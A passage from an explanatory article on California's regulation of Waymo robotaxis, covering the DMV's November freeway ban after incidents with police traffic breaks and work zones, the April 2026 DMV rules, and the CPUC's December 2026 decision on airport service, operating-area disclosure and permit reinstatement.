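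Waymo stopped offering freeway rides on November 11 in all five regions that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The California DMV has no authority outside the state, so the pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was Waymo's choice. The company had added freeway rides in Austin only in September. It said it wanted to evaluate its performance, would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, and was working with the DMV to resume service.

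In its public statement, Waymo emphasized that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and did not mention Interstate 280. The company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The cases in April and May make that description hard to accept for the work zones.

Later in November, Waymo filed two more federal recalls. One covers how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, and Engadget reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other covers intersections where a person is directing traffic. Waymo had sent an update for that problem earlier in the month, after a collision involving an officer directing traffic.

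The second recall concerns city streets, where Waymo's service continued, so the freeway ban does not address a car that misreads an officer at an intersection. As Waymo described them, neither recall clearly covers a traffic break, which involves no closed lane or intersection.

The ban was still in force in late November. The previous pause lasted about two months, from May 19 until late July, when MyNewsLA says freeway operations resumed. During that pause, Waymo could decide for itself when its cars were ready, but this time the DMV also has to agree, at least in California.

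### From Long Beach to Irvine without the 405

The CPUC's August approval remained valid without amendment because Waymo can charge for driverless rides only on roads where the DMV lets its cars drive.

Suppose a rider in downtown Long Beach wants to go to Irvine, about 25 miles away. Both cities are in the territory added in August. MyNewsLA describes them as part of Waymo's service area, although it may have meant the area where Waymo is permitted to operate. The usual route is Interstate 405, with perhaps 22 miles on the freeway and 3 on city streets. The times below are these distances divided by assumed average speeds.

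| Route | Main 22 miles | Other 3 miles, at 20 mph | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway in light traffic, at 50 mph | 26 minutes | 9 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Freeway at rush hour, at 25 mph | 53 minutes | 9 minutes | 62 minutes |
| City streets only, at 20 mph | 66 minutes | 9 minutes | 75 minutes |

In light traffic, the ban more than doubles the length of the ride. At rush hour it adds only 13 minutes in this example, though the difference would probably be larger in practice because city streets slow down too. The car is also occupied for longer, so Waymo can sell fewer rides with it or has to charge more for each one. Uber drivers can still take the 405. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) made the same point in comparing Waymo's routes, ride times and cost with those of Uber and Lyft.

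Some trips have no practical street route. The direct road from San Francisco to Oakland is the Bay Bridge, which carries Interstate 80, so the ban appears to close it to driverless Waymos. Driving around the southern end of the bay is roughly 90 miles, compared with about 10 across the bridge. Waymo has permission to charge riders in both cities, but it can hardly sell rides between them while the ban lasts.

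San Diego's riders lost less because Waymo had not offered freeway rides there, and its initial service area was small enough for most trips to use ordinary streets. The ban mattered more for Waymo's plans, because the permitted territory consists largely of suburbs connected by freeways.

If the DMV lifts the restriction, Waymo can probably charge for freeway rides again without asking the CPUC, since staff approved those rides in August and never withdrew the approval. Waymo would need to file another advice letter if a fix materially changed its Passenger Safety Plan.

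### The rules the DMV used

The California DMV adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations on April 28, 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department can impose targeted restrictions on a company when public safety requires them, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. A freeway ban fits this description.

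The wording of the finding also suggests that the DMV relied on the April rules. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the phrase "imminent hazard" appears in two sections on the DMV's power to withdraw permits, 227.48(c) for testing and 228.24(b)(9) for deployment. The DMV used the same phrase in November and restricted one permit of each kind. Its reported statements don't cite section numbers, but the ban almost certainly rests on these provisions and the new power to set targeted limits.

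The older rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, let the DMV suspend or revoke a deployment permit after 30 days' written notice. The DMV could also suspend a permit immediately in urgent cases, as it did with Cruise in 2023. Suspending Waymo's deployment permit would have stopped its driverless rides on city streets too, and the CPUC's permission would have lapsed automatically.

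A targeted limit avoids that. It also makes the DMV more likely to act, because a regulator that can only shut down a whole service may hesitate over a problem confined to one type of road. But it could leave a serious fault partly unaddressed, for example if cars that misread police on freeways also misread them downtown.

### What else changed in April

The most important change for future expansions is the safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicles are safe enough to operate. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires it to cover five areas:

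- functional safety, which concerns failures of hardware or software;
- safety of the intended function, which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has broken;
- the safety of the artificial intelligence;
- cybersecurity;
- operational safety.

The freeway incidents seem to belong mainly to the second area. At Burlingame, the cars were working but did the wrong thing, and no one has reported a sensor failure.

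Inside Global Tech says the DMV will evaluate the substance of a safety case and may bring in outside experts. CPUC staff, by contrast, check whether a Passenger Safety Plan is complete. The DMV has a lot of discretion because it must decide whether the cars pose an "unreasonable risk," a term the regulations do not define.

The DMV approved Waymo's 18-county map five months before adopting the rules, so the map did not go through this process. To add Fresno now, Waymo would have to submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the area where it intended to operate. It would also have to certify that it had told local authorities when service would begin and which hours and public roads it would cover.

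A company with no prior testing must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy driverless cars. The regulations also allowed heavy driverless trucks in California for the first time, requiring 500,000 miles at each stage. The California Teamsters promised to challenge the rules in court.

### Police notices and emergency zones

Since July 1, 2026, companies have had 72 hours to respond when police send them a notice of noncompliance. A Highway Patrol officer could presumably have issued one over the Interstate 280 incident, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The notices should give the DMV a record of violations that officers see, which is useful because many dangerous mistakes cause no crash.

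The emergency rules took effect on the same date. A company must have enough staff on a dedicated phone line to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials near a car must be able to reach remote staff through the car's voice system in the same time. The staff must be able to immobilize the car, let officials move it, or make it move as officials direct.

When emergency officials send an electronic geofencing message ordering robotaxis out of an area, the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. The cars may take longer to leave, and a car stuck in a crowd, as at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, might not be able to leave at all.

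These zones would work best for a fire or a police operation that stays in one place. They would work poorly for a traffic break, because the patrol cars are moving and may finish before the message reaches the fleet. They could help with a freeway work zone if an official treated it as an emergency, but road crews close lanes every day, and a robotaxi ought to handle those closures without a message.

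Companies must also certify that they have a process for continually updating their maps as roads change, using reliable public information where appropriate. This process could add a closure to the maps if the state announced it in advance. It would not help much if crews moved the cones an hour early, so the car would still have to detect the closure itself.

### The CPUC's vote on December 3

The CPUC opened its rulemaking on autonomous vehicles, R.25-08-013, on August 28, 2025. In its announcement, the CPUC (2025) invited companies, consumer advocates and transit agencies to take part. Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed the first decision on September 4, 2026. The commissioners voted 5 to 0 to adopt it on December 3 as Decision 26-12-001.

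The CPUC finished taking the main comments on these issues on February 17, almost nine months before Burlingame, so the decision is not a response to the freeway incidents. Only three members of the public commented, and all asked for more openness about where and how the cars may operate.

The commissioners changed some of Baker's text before adopting it. The right-hand column is based on a report by Teslarati, a news site that focused mainly on what the decision meant for Tesla.

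| Subject | Baker's September proposal | Decision adopted in December |
|---|---|---|
| Airports | Allow service under all four permits if the airport agrees; companies running driverless cars must also address airport risks in their safety plans | Allow service under all four permits if the airport agrees; the company tells the CPUC by email |
| Public operating areas | Publish maps, hours, road types, weather and speeds for two more permit classes | Same expansion, though staff can link to the DMV's information |
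| New vehicle types | File an updated plan for informing riders and getting their consent; driverless services must also update their safety plans | File an updated plan for informing riders and getting their consent |
| Return after a DMV suspension | Staff may restore the permit once the company shows it has fixed the problem | The DMV's reinstatement can be enough unless a passenger safety issue remains for the CPUC |

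The biggest practical change was airport access, mostly for Zoox, because its driverless pilot permit had not allowed airport rides. Waymo's deployment permit already allowed them, and Waymo was serving San José's airport and limited points at San Francisco's. Passenger Terminal Today's *Autonomous taxi service approved to begin passenger operations at San Francisco Airport* reported that the San Francisco service began on January 29, 2026, for selected riders, at a rental car center connected to the terminals by a people mover.

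The adopted decision requires less than Baker had proposed. His draft would have required Waymo to send the CPUC an updated safety plan for its existing airport service within 30 days. It would also have required staff to publish each airport's written permission, which the adopted decision makes optional. The commissioners also declined to collect separate data on airport trips, which Los Angeles's transportation department, SEIU and San Francisco's taxi drivers had wanted.

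The decision doesn't require airports to let robotaxis in, and San Diego's council can keep asking its airport authority to ban them. Even where an airport agrees, Waymo's trips may be much longer until the freeway ban ends, as Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, a Polish report on the ban, pointed out.

The rule on public operating areas also changes little for the August permission, because Waymo had to publish its map and driving conditions with its advice letter. The rule mainly helps people find out about services at an earlier stage. Tesla argued that operating areas can be trade secrets, but the commissioners required companies to disclose only general limits, not the technology behind them.

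Baker's draft would have kept the process for new vehicles that Waymo used for the Ojai, which required an updated safety plan, proof of DMV approval and a Tier 2 advice letter. The commissioners put off larger questions about vehicles built without steering wheels or pedals because they had little evidence from real service. They added no separate rule on rider consent for such vehicles.

### Coming back from a suspension

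The rule on reinstatement does not apply to the freeway ban, because the DMV restricted Waymo's permit without suspending it. If the DMV did suspend the permit, the CPUC's permission would stop automatically and the rule would apply. The commission's earlier decisions gave no clear procedure for restoring that permission. The 2018 decision on pilot permits required the CPUC to determine that service was safe to resume, while the 2020 Deployment Decision required only that the DMV reinstate its permit first.

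SEIU wanted local governments and the public to take part in any reinstatement. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla wanted the DMV's approval to be enough when the CPUC had suspended a permit only because the DMV did. The companies got most of what they asked for. This makes sense when the problem is purely about driving, because a second investigation by an agency that does not test driving would add delay but little expertise.

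It can be difficult to decide which problems are purely about driving. CBS News described a ride in May in which a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and Slade's fiancée drove through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade said they thought they were going to die. The cause was bad driving, which the DMV regulates, but the CPUC is responsible for how a company looks after frightened passengers. If a case like this led to a suspension, CPUC staff would have to decide whether there was anything left for them to review.

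Baker's draft also rejected a request that looks more important since November. A company must attest to 30 days of driving on California roads when it first applies for a CPUC permit, and Los Angeles's transportation department wanted a new attestation for some later changes, such as expanding to a new road type like freeways. The draft's reason was that an established company already has on-road experience.

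City driving is weak evidence of how a car will handle a freeway closure, so Los Angeles had a point. But 30 days would have been far too short to catch this problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo had tested on California highways for years before it offered public freeway rides. The Burlingame incident came a year after those rides began.

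### What the rulemaking has left undecided

The commissioners postponed a decision on whether children may ride alone, and the existing ban on it remains until then. Options include applying the rules for Uber and Lyft, which cover background checks and live trip tracking by parents, and requiring background checks for remote staff who deal with minors. SEIU's complaint continues separately.

The CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking* had also raised several questions that the December decision did not settle:

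- who is responsible for safety and data when Uber or another platform sends a rider a robotaxi that a different company operates;
- whether privately owned self-driving cars may carry paying passengers;
- what drivers and riders should know about driver-assistance software such as Tesla's;
- whether driverless shared rides need more protection against harassment;
- how many support agents a company must have, and how fast they must answer;
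- which changes "materially affect" a safety plan and therefore need a new advice letter.

The last question could affect Waymo's return to freeways if the company's fixes change how it looks after riders during a police stop or road closure.

In August, CPUC staff told San Diego's transit agency and taxi committee to take their arguments about local control and taxi competition to this rulemaking. The CPUC did not list either subject among its questions when it opened the case, and it resolved neither in December. The commission can still add them, but it aimed to finish within 18 months, by the end of February 2027.
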